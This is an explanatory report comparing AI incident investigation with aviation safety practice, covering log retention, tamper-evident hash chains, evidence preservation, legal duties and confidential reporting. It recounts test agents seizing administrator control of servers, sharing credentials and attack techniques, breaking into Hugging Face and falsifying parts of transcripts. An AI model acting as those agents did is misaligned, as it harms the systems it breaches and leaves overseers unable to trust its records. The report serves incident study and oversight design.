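Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. They recommend similarly keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. They also recommend a longer initial period where an incident is more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so investigators may have very little evidence if an incident occurs.

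Privacy is a good reason to delete customers' conversations quickly. It applies much less to a company's tests of its own models, where the main objection to keeping logs is the cost of storage. A company could reasonably keep the logs from those tests much longer, especially when it has deliberately switched off safeguards.

### How to detect changes to a log

A record is of limited use if someone can alter it without leaving a trace. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns any text or file into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can practically find another input with the same code. An investigator who hashes a model's weights on the day of the incident can hash them again a year later and compare the codes to check that the weights haven't changed.

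A log keeps growing, so engineers link its entries in a chain. The code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the entry at position i and h(i) is its code. The example below starts from 0000 and uses invented four-character codes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Calculation | Code |
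|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent starts task | H(0000, entry 1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04 Agent requests internet access | H(7c1e, entry 2) | a904 |
| 3 | 09:05 Supervisor approves request | H(a904, entry 3) | 52bd |

If someone later changes entry 2 to "Agent reads manual", anyone who repeats the calculation will get, say, e3f7 instead of a904 and know that something is wrong. If the forger replaces the stored code with e3f7, the check fails at entry 3 instead, because that entry's code, 52bd, depended on a904. Deleting entry 2, inserting a new entry before it or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

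But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every code from the altered entry onwards, producing a new chain with no visible fault. Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone removes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that a supervisor approved the request.

An outside copy of the latest code solves both problems. If an auditor received 52bd at 09:06, neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one will end in that code. The auditor does not need to see the log, so a company could send its codes to a regulator without handing over trade secrets or users' conversations. The copy protects only entries made before the last code was sent. If the company sends one every hour, someone could still remove up to an hour of entries from the end.

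The chain of codes cannot show whether an entry was true when it was written. If somebody lied in entry 3 and the supervisor never approved anything, the chain will preserve the lie. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as the opening of the door plug at Boeing's factory.

An AI system should therefore not be able to write or edit the record that investigators will use to judge it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts studied, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements may refer to different records, but the precaution applies in either case. Separate software should observe the agent from outside its environment, using credentials that the agent cannot reach, and promptly send the record to storage that the environment's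 administrators cannot change.

The last condition matters because an agent may become an administrator. OpenAI copied the agents' main message board for investigators on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the computers running it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. If OpenAI had chained the entries and sent the codes elsewhere every hour, investigators could have checked nearly everything written before the takeover for alterations.

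Most of their transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of restarts, and none gave the times of individual actions. The investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. A separate log of who or what had shut agents down might have shown why.

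### Stopping the damage without destroying the evidence

Containment, which means stopping an incident from doing further harm, often damages evidence. Shutting down a compromised server stops the intruder but clears the server's memory. Rebuilding it removes the intruder's tools and the traces of how they worked. Leaving it untouched for the investigators may give the intruder time to reach other machines.

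OpenAI faced this choice in early July. The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July, and on 5 July responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and brought a clean replacement online shortly after 01:00 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after OpenAI says the discovery was made. The company told Wijk and colleagues that replacing the service erased all the messages on the board that agents had been using.

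It is less clear what survived. OpenAI also says of the compromised service that it "preserved its storage" on 5 July, before the rebuild. Willison, drawing on the company's talk, lists deleting the messages among the repairs. Both accounts can be true if the messages were deleted from the working service but kept in a stored copy. OpenAI can still quote a message of 12 May, so at least some of the text survived, either in such a copy or in the agents' transcripts. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI assured them that no critical steps were missing, but they could not check this.

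Saving a full copy of the board for investigators before the rebuild would have been a modest burden. Artifactory was already down, so copying the board first might have kept researchers waiting a few more hours. The copy would have needed storage space, as well as tight security because agents had been posting credentials and attack techniques on the board. For comparison, the part of the rebuilt service that held the next board contained about 20 million files and folders by 20 July, though many were little more than names.

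The copy would have preserved a record of what the agents had taught one another since May, and it might also have helped OpenAI notice what they did next. The leaders of OpenAI's response missed the board's significance, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents built a new board, and within three days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Someone who had read the old messages before the restart would have had good reason to look for new ones. OpenAI may have had a copy that nobody read, which would not have helped.

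None of this implies that the responders wanted to hide anything. They replaced a compromised server with a clean version, which is normal practice, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer the same day.

On 20 July the responders worked in a better order, preserving files before removing them. Agents had been storing the files in an account on another company's service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of the files were public, so there was a strong case for deleting them at once. Among the preserved files, OpenAI's staff found credentials for Hugging Face. When they warned Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. Its investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.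 They might have taken longer to make the connection if OpenAI had deleted the files without preserving them.

Some measures contain a failure without destroying evidence. Disconnecting a machine from the network stops an intruder from using it remotely but leaves its memory intact to be copied. Disabling an account or folder prevents its use but preserves its contents. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 folders that agents had used for messages, but deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. If responders have to wipe something urgently, they can preserve most of what an investigator needs by copying it first and recording who wiped it, when and why.

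### Legal duties to preserve

Aviation law requires an airline to preserve its records as soon as an accident happens. For most AI incidents in the United States, a company's duty to preserve records begins when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. It then has to issue a litigation hold, an internal order to stop deleting relevant material, including by automatic deletion. If electronic records are permanently lost because the company did not take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

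Fifteen state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), sent OpenAI a letter dated 3 August asking it to preserve eleven classes of material, covering the intrusion, the unreleased model, earlier incidents, internal reviews, public statements and staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that failing to do so could lead to court sanctions if a lawsuit followed. They also demanded that OpenAI protect from retaliation employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity.

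The letter came 13 days after OpenAI admitted its role and 28 days after the rebuild of 6 July. It could help to protect logs, emails and model weights, but anything in the upper rows of the volatility table was already lost. The duty to preserve evidence may have begun before the letter, but on 6 July OpenAI thought it was dealing with an internal outage and had little reason to expect a lawsuit. A rule triggered by the event itself, like aviation's, would have applied sooner if its definition of a reportable event included an AI agent taking control of a company server.

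The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued later in August, went further, ordering OpenAI to preserve relevant documents and report any loss immediately. For each document that no longer existed, OpenAI had to state who destroyed it, when, how and why. It also had to produce every earlier version of each document it handed over, which makes it harder to revise an internal account quietly. Lawyers could withhold privileged material, but they had to list it and keep the originals unaltered. California's attorney general also served an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

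These orders are designed for litigation, and parts of them suit a safety investigation poorly. Alabama asks for documents as images of letter-size pages with searchable text, unless the parties agree otherwise. A single agent transcript can run to millions of tokens, which would fill thousands of these pages. More seriously, the Alabama Attorney General asked OpenAI to name every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of its model testing. Those employees may be valuable witnesses, but naming them could discourage others from raising concerns.

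A preservation order also normally leaves the evidence with the company, whereas the NTSB takes custody of a flight recorder. Outsiders therefore still depend on the company to identify and keep the right records.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties whether or not there is a lawsuit. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. That would cover the 90 days in OpenAI's timeline. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect these rules to improve the evidence available after an incident to a business using someone else's model, though the Act does not define how to prove which version of the model was running.

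Article 73(6) is the Act's closest equivalent to aviation's ban on disturbing wreckage. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission. The provision restricts investigations that alter the system, so it is debatable whether it also covers an emergency repair like the one on 6 July.

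The Act originally set most of these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even when they apply, they may not cover a case like OpenAI's, because these articles concern high-risk systems that a provider has put on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal test, and the main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

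## Collecting confidential reports: how aviation's system works

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport led TWA flight 514 to divert to Dulles. The Boeing 727 came down through cloud and hit a mountain about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

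According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), a controller cleared flight 514 for its approach while it was 44 miles out, without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude meant only for a later part of the approach. He noticed his chart required 3,400 feet on one route towards the airport, but decided this did not apply because he was not on that route. Pilots had grown used to controllers guiding them by radar, and he believed a controller would have set a limit if there were high ground ahead. The controller expected the crew to follow the altitudes on the chart.

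The crew in October had also descended to 1,800 feet too early, and realised it only when they reviewed the approach after landing. They told their airline. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, identifies the airline as United. In January United had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them.

United looked into the report. Its representative contacted the Dulles tower and afterward believed that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport and would usually monitor the flights on radar. Several United pilots reviewed the chart, and all read it correctly. The airline decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and sent its own crews a notice that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own. United could have described the hazard to other airlines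 without breaking its promise to hide the identities of the people involved, but the industry had no regular way to pass on such a warning.

Sharing the warning might not have been enough, because the FAA already knew about the ambiguity. The US Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that confusion over these clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors in the crash.

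### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said that people didn't report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and asked the FAA to offer immunity to those who did. The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. On an early version of the form, it promised not to take disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. But the form went to the agency that could suspend a pilot's licence, so people needed a good deal of trust in the FAA to use it.

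The FAA recognised this and asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted the data to study human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

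NASA takes further steps to keep the system independent. Its analysts are mostly retired or active pilots, retired controllers and mechanics. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. An advisory committee with members from across aviation reviews proposed changes before NASA makes them. In the early years, committee members also promoted the system to their unions, and NASA credits this promotion for much of the system's acceptance.

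The FAA still pays for most of the system, so the system is not financially independent of the agency. When the government asked for public comments on the system in 2025, AVweb's *Comments Sought On Blame-Free Aviation Incident Reporting* described the review as fairly routine but noted concern that a weak response could lead to the system's closure.

### What happens to a report

A report in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly newsletter, shows the kind of information the system collects. A private pilot flying north along the Californian coast radioed air traffic control at least four times before reaching the controlled airspace around Monterey, but nobody answered. The pilot descended to pass under the outer part of that airspace, then turned to follow the shoreline to stay within gliding distance of land, and strayed half a mile into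 the inner part for about a minute.

Radar could have shown the intrusion, but not the unanswered calls or the reason for the turn. The pilot admitted losing track of the airspace and choosing a poor route. The pilot also said that radio reception south of Carmel had been bad for many years, and suggested that a relay station on a nearby ridge would fix it.

People can file a report like this online or by post. The form includes an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for accidents and crimes, which they must pass on to other authorities, and for hazards that need urgent attention. They also group reports of the same event, so accounts from a pilot and a controller can become one record.

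The analysts then choose which reports to study in full, and may telephone a reporter if something is unclear. In the Monterey case, an analyst might ask exactly where and at what altitude the radio calls had failed. The practical advantage of a confidential report over an anonymous one is that the body receiving it can contact the author, whose identity it hides from everyone else.

After the analysis, NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter and keeps no copy. The stamped strip proves that the reporter filed on time. The analysts also de-identify the report by removing whatever would reveal the people or organisation it concerns. In the same newsletter, for example, another pilot's account calls the airports "ZZZ1" and "ZZZ2". After a final check, NASA adds the record to a public database and destroys the original.

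A report is therefore confidential at first and later becomes anonymous even to NASA, which then has no names to leak or hand over. But a researcher who finds an interesting record years later cannot question the person who filed it.

If a report reveals a hazard, the analysts can send a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, without waiting for the full analysis. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport led a representative to promise to enlarge and move the X painted on a closed area. Another alert concerned a holding pattern whose direction differed between two charts. About a quarter of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 were about the condition of airport facilities.

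The system marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2026. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts. The system averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and received 11,992 in June 2026. Some of the growth comes from airlines, which can now send NASA copies of the reports their staff file with them.

### The exact terms of the immunity

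People who report mistakes are promised limited immunity, meaning they won't be punished except in stated cases. This immunity restricts how the FAA may use their reports and waives penalties.

14 CFR 91.25, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* regulation, bars the agency from using a report sent to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. Information about accidents or criminal offences is not protected, because the programme excludes it. But the FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. The Monterey pilot's aircraft was broadcasting its position, so the agency could have discovered the intrusion without any report.

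The waiver applies in such a case. Its terms are in Advisory Circular 00-46F, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
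- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found the person to have committed a violation in the five years before the event.
- The person proves that they completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA reasons that filing a report shows a constructive attitude, which tends to prevent future violations. Pilots can file as many reports as they like. But if the FAA finds a violation and waives the penalty, that finding could rule out another waiver for five years.

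The exclusions matter most to people who misunderstand them, because NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. NASA tells people not to send it such reports.

The two promises also differ in legal strength. The restriction on using reports is a regulation, but the waiver is in a circular that states its contents lack the force of law. Both apply only to the FAA, so neither stops an employer from disciplining a pilot or an injured passenger from suing one.

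### Systems that bring in the employer

An airline can often fix a problem faster than NASA can find someone to alert. Since 1994 many airlines have run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, and by March 2025, 262 operators had 767 of them. A committee with members from the company, the employees' union and the FAA reviews each report. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, if all the members agree to accept a report, the FAA will generally take no action against the reporter, and the committee usually works out a remedy. If the committee rejects the report, the FAA may take enforcement action.

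Unlike NASA, the committee can change a procedure or retrain a crew. But staff have to trust their employer. NASA has warned that liability concerns can distort a company's internal inquiries, that reporters may hold back, and that a company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information. Lessons may also stay inside the company, as United's did in 1974. Most airline programmes now reduce this risk by sharing their reports with NASA.

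The US railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) combines the two approaches. NASA receives each report, removes the names and passes it to a team from the railway, its unions and the Federal Railroad Administration. The team can recommend changes without knowing who reported the problem.

Britain's Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which dates from 1982, is a charity. Its staff can raise a concern with a company or regulator if the reporter agrees. Expert advisers discuss de-identified reports. CHIRP offers reporters confidentiality but cannot promise them immunity.

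| System | Who receives the report | Who reviews it | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | NASA's analysts | FAA waives fines and suspensions, on the conditions above |
| Airline programmes | The airline | Company, union and FAA together | FAA generally takes no action if all agree to accept the report |
| C3RS | NASA | Railway, unions and regulator together, without names | Railway and regulator agree not to punish qualifying close calls |
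| CHIRP | An independent charity | The charity's staff and expert advisers | None beyond confidentiality |

### Does protection produce more reports?

Danish air traffic controllers used to risk penalties if they reported their own mistakes, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that kept reports confidential and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours. The law excluded accidents, sabotage and negligence caused by drink or drugs. It was an early attempt to write what aviation calls a just culture into law. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg reported in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that controllers at Naviair, the country's air traffic service, filed 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year.

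Danish airspace cannot have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people becoming more willing to report or counting more events as reportable. The law that granted immunity also made it an offence to fail to report an incident or to break a reporter's confidentiality. Nørbjerg's figures cover one organisation and have no comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the increase was due to immunity.

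Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, found a similar pattern without any change in the law. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals. Nurse investigators gathered the errors over about six months from patients' charts and from staff, and staff answered a survey about their teamwork and nurse managers. The better-led units had more detected errors, although Edmondson had expected them to have fewer. The highest detected error rate among the units was about ten times the lowest.

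One explanation was that good teams were more willing to talk about their mistakes. To explore this, a second researcher observed and interviewed staff in the units without knowing the error rates or survey results. In some units people treated mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while in others they expected blame. Openness and detected error rates were closely correlated, with more errors detected in the more open units. But the sample was only eight units, and nobody had a count of the errors that stayed hidden. The study is good evidence that a low error count can be a sign of fear, but it does not prove that the open units made fewer errors.

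More reports are useful only if somebody learns from them, and an evaluation of C3RS offers some evidence that accidents fall afterwards. In *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2012), Joyce Ranney and Thomas Raslear found that one trial site was moving 31% more railcars between incidents than before the system began, which is equivalent to about 24% fewer incidents per car moved (1 − 1/1.31). This is encouraging, but it comes from a single site, and a railway that volunteers for a safety trial may be making other improvements at the same time.

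ASRS contributed to changes including the 1981 rule that limits cockpit conversation to essentials during critical parts of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### What a count of reports can show

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose an airline has 100 altitude mistakes in a year and its pilots report 20% of them. The next year it has only 80, but pilots have come to trust the system and report half. Reports double from 20 to 40 while mistakes fall by a fifth. The airline is safer and has twice as many accounts to learn from, but someone who saw only the reports would think it was getting worse.

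A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), a US industry group, filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that seasonal effects, safer flying or better training may explain the drop, but so may lower participation. Regulatory violations fell from six to none over the same months, which fits safer flying, though six is too few to prove much.

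Reports from US Air Force transport and tanker units fell similarly, from 688 in the 2024 financial year to a projected 543 in 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats the decline as a cause for concern. That seems the safer assumption until someone has checked the cause, because a unit that mistakes fewer reports for better safety will not look for the missing ones.

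The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft. Dividing reports by flights would correct for that but would not give an accident or incident rate, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

That share also varies with the type of event. Pilots have most to gain from the waiver when the FAA might find out about a violation anyway, so airspace intrusions that show up on radar are probably over-represented. The FAA notes that some people may report mainly to reduce their culpability, although it thinks this has become less common. It also warns that nobody checks most reports for accuracy. Even experienced pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.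 For these reasons the FAA advises against using the database to work out trends, but recommends it for finding hazards that deserve further study.

*An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Research Council, 2009) explains that estimating a rate requires a random sample from a known population. NASA tried to get one by selecting pilots and asking each about every relevant event during a set period. This way, the results didn't depend on who chose to come forward, though pilots could still misremember events. The National Research Council also found that the survey's questions to pilots outside the main airlines combined quite different kinds of flying, which nobody could separate afterwards.

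Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard even if they aren't representative. One credible account of a misleading chart is enough reason to look at the chart. After the October 1974 near miss, other airlines needed to know that a trained crew had misread the Dulles approach, regardless of how often pilots did so.

### When reports pile up

Hospitals in many countries copied aviation's reporting systems, but some critics think they valued the number of reports over what anyone did with them. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and used the totals to judge safety, but put too little effort into investigating. He found that airline safety specialists, by contrast, looked for reports that revealed something new or surprising and used them to start an inquiry.

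Collecting many reports can do harm if nobody has time to read them. Staff who never hear back may stop reporting, and managers may cite the number of reports as proof that they take safety seriously. Flight 514 supports Macrae's concern, since TWA gave the FAA a clear written warning more than four years before the crash and the FAA did not resolve the problem.

One reply is that collecting fewer reports would not solve this, because people often cannot tell which ones matter. United took its crew's report seriously and investigated it. But the airline had only one near miss to examine, and several pilots had read the chart correctly, so the event looked like one crew's slip. If other airlines' crews had reported trouble with the same approach, an analyst might have suspected the chart or the wording of the clearance. A shared system needs many routine reports to reveal such patterns.

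Macrae does not want to abolish reporting, and NASA largely agrees with him about its purpose. NASA considers feedback to reporters and the industry far more important than efficient data collection. Its screening also focuses analysts' time on a minority of reports, and the newsletter shows reporters that someone reads their reports.

Even a good reporting system can collect warnings that nobody acts on. In NASA's August 2026 newsletter, an air traffic controller described a jet and a small aircraft on a collision course near Teterboro, New Jersey. The approach there leaves jets unprotected from aircraft that are not in contact with controllers. Controllers had been "screaming about this for years", and this one begged anyone with the power to change the approach to do so.

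NASA issued 35 alerts in June 2026. Its monthly newsletter lists the subjects of the alerts but not how many led to a repair. In 1976, NASA reported that the FAA or another recipient had responded to 108 of the first 130 alerts. Current counts of responses and of hazards fixed would be a better measure of whether the system works than the number of reports it receives.

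## Deciding what is protected and what is punished

Every protection for reporters described so far has exceptions. The FAA will not waive a pilot's penalty for a deliberate violation, and Denmark's law did not cover sabotage. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that a complete amnesty is neither feasible nor desirable. A few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working while drunk, deserve punishment, and staff would not believe in a system that excused them.

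Punishing every error does not work either. In *Alidair v Taylor* (1978), a British case about an airline pilot's dismissal, Lord Denning held that in some highly skilled jobs a single failure to meet the standard can justify sacking someone. James Reason replied that everyone in such jobs will fall short at some time, so on that principle an employer would have to sack them all. "Blame-free" reporting therefore means not blaming people for honest mistakes, and organisations need a way to recognise such mistakes.

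### What European aviation law protects

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) governs the reporting of safety problems in civil aviation. It defines a just culture as one in which front-line operators and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

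The regulation requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and many other workers to report significant events within 72 hours. Because reporting is mandatory, the regulation also has to limit what others can do with the reports, and Article 16 sets those limits.

| Who must comply | What they must not do | How far the limit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that they know about only from a report | National criminal law takes precedence |
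| Authorities in disciplinary or administrative proceedings | Use a report against its author or anyone it mentions | Governments may extend this to civil and criminal cases, but need not |
| Employers | Treat staff worse because of what a report contains | Covers both the author and anyone the report mentions |

A mechanic can therefore describe a shared mistake without exposing a colleague. But officials can still start proceedings if they learn of a breach in some other way, and an injured passenger can still sue. According to the preamble, someone who has a duty to report an event but deliberately keeps quiet should lose protection, even if a colleague reports it.

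All three protections lapse in cases of wilful misconduct. They also lapse if someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness is not nearly enough. A mechanic who forgets to tighten a fitting after an interruption would keep his protection, but he would probably lose it if he knew the fitting was loose and signed the aircraft off because he wanted to go home.

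Each employer must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Each country must also name a body to which staff can complain if they think an employer has broken the rules.

### The substitution test

The regulation gives no procedure for telling an honest mistake from gross negligence. Reason recommends a test that he credits to Neil Johnston. Would someone else from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, probably have acted differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time? If not, blaming the individual only hides faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking the individual's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar.

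The test is one of a series of questions that Reason applies separately to each unsafe act in an accident. An investigator asks the questions in the table in order and stops at the first "yes".

| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? | Sabotage or other malevolent damage |
| Had they taken an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if a medical condition explains it |
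| Did they knowingly break a safe operating procedure? | Possible reckless violation if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation |
| Would a comparable person probably have acted differently? | Possible negligent error, or a system-induced error if poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless error, but the person needs training or counselling |

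If the answer to every question is no, Reason calls the act a blameless error.

In 1974, the captain of TWA flight 514 misread an ambiguously worded clearance near Dulles. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier, which suggests that other pilots could have misread it too. If the captain had survived, punishing him would have left the wording in place for the next crew.

Several other United pilots read the chart correctly, which could be used to blame him, but they were reviewing it after the event, and Johnston's question is about how things looked in the air. The wording of the test is also a problem. Suppose that 30% of trained pilots would misread a certain clearance. A replacement would probably have read it correctly, so a pilot who misread it fails the test, even though the clearance is plainly dangerous. Asking colleagues gives a fairer answer here, since few could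 be sure that they would have read it correctly.

People often let the outcome affect their judgment, although the test takes no account of it. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* notes that hindsight skews judgment according to the severity of the outcome. Reason describes a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975, whose co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" instead of "seven five zero zero". He set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet lower than the airfield. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground little more than 200 feet below. Near an airport at sea level, the same mishearing might have had no consequences.

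An engineer who switches off logging to meet a deadline is harder to judge. Suppose her company requires logs of every test, but logging slows the tests down and her managers have set a date she cannot meet with it on. She knowingly broke the rule, so investigators next need to ask whether the rule was workable. If she could not have obeyed both the rule and her managers, Reason would call this a system-induced violation. If she could have asked for two more days or kept a smaller log, it may have been reckless. She might say everyone knew the deadline meant switching off logging, and the managers might say nobody told them. Investigators should ask the same questions about the managers' decision, including whether comparable managers would have set that date without checking what it required.

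In *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025), a laboratory worker describes how senior staff taught newcomers to pour liquid into centrifuge tubes by eye instead of weighing the tubes to balance them, as the procedure required. When the centrifuge exploded, people accused its last user of not balancing the tubes, although nobody had been doing so. The last user's colleagues might well admit that they would have done the same. That would show that singling out the last user was unfair, but not that the practice was acceptable, because a whole team can share a bad habit.

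Experiments suggest that people often disagree about cases like the engineer's. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed animated films of health-care incidents to 449 people in Spain, including clinicians, managers, journalists and patient representatives. Participants classified each unsafe act as an honest error, at-risk behaviour or reckless behaviour. At-risk behaviour meant skipping an expected safeguard, often because the risk had come to seem normal. Participants' answers matched the researchers' 48.4% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. Agreement was 67.4% for reckless acts and 46.0% for at-risk ones.

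The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases and set the reference answers by their own consensus, so people may agree more about everyday incidents. But staff most need to know how their employer will treat them in borderline cases.

A manager who deletes a log to hide what happened is easier to judge. He intended both the act and its consequence, so an investigator would stop at the first question. The EU's term for this is wilful misconduct. US law makes the physical equivalent a crime. Under section 1155 in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, anyone who knowingly and without authority removes, conceals or withholds part of an aircraft after an accident faces up to ten years in prison.

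However, the manager may say that he was freeing storage space, removing customers' private data or, like OpenAI's engineers in July, replacing a compromised server. Investigators can check such a claim by finding out whether he knew about the incident, whether he kept a copy, and whether he deleted other logs of the same age.

If investigators began with the substitution test, they could excuse a cover-up because it was common. An aviation worker quoted in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* recalled that in the early 1990s, air traffic staff who had a serious incident would say nothing for 30 days, after which the radar and voice tapes were sent for reuse. They called this being part of the "30-day club". A comparable controller would probably have kept quiet too. Punishing a few of them would have done little to end the practice, since fear of punishment was a good reason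 to stay silent. The same worker said reporting became established only after it became compulsory.

### Protecting the person and protecting the information

Protecting a person is different from protecting their statement. A hospital could promise not to dismiss a nurse for an honest mistake but let a plaintiff's lawyer read her statement. It could also keep her statement secret but dismiss her based on what her colleagues reported.

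The safety researcher Sidney Dekker opens *Just Culture* with the case of Keith Ramstead, a heart surgeon in New Zealand. A professional college reviewed Ramstead's work and found that he had managed seven cases incompetently. The review reached the police, and their investigation led to a manslaughter prosecution over the deaths of three patients. Whether or not the charge was justified, other surgeons could see that a review by their own profession might reach the police.

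The High Court in England had to decide how far to protect such information after an air crash. On 22 August 2015 an old Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a main road during an air show at Shoreham, on the south coast, killing eleven people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived and gave statements to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The police wanted those statements, cockpit footage, and the AAIB's test results for their criminal investigation. The court's ruling in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016) was apparently the first on such a request in England and Wales.

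The judges had to apply the balancing test that protects cockpit recordings under paragraph 5.12 of ICAO's Annex 13. The test also covers witness statements, private medical information, communications between people operating the aircraft, and investigators' opinions. The judicial authority must weigh disclosure against the harm it may do, at home and abroad, to the current investigation and future ones.

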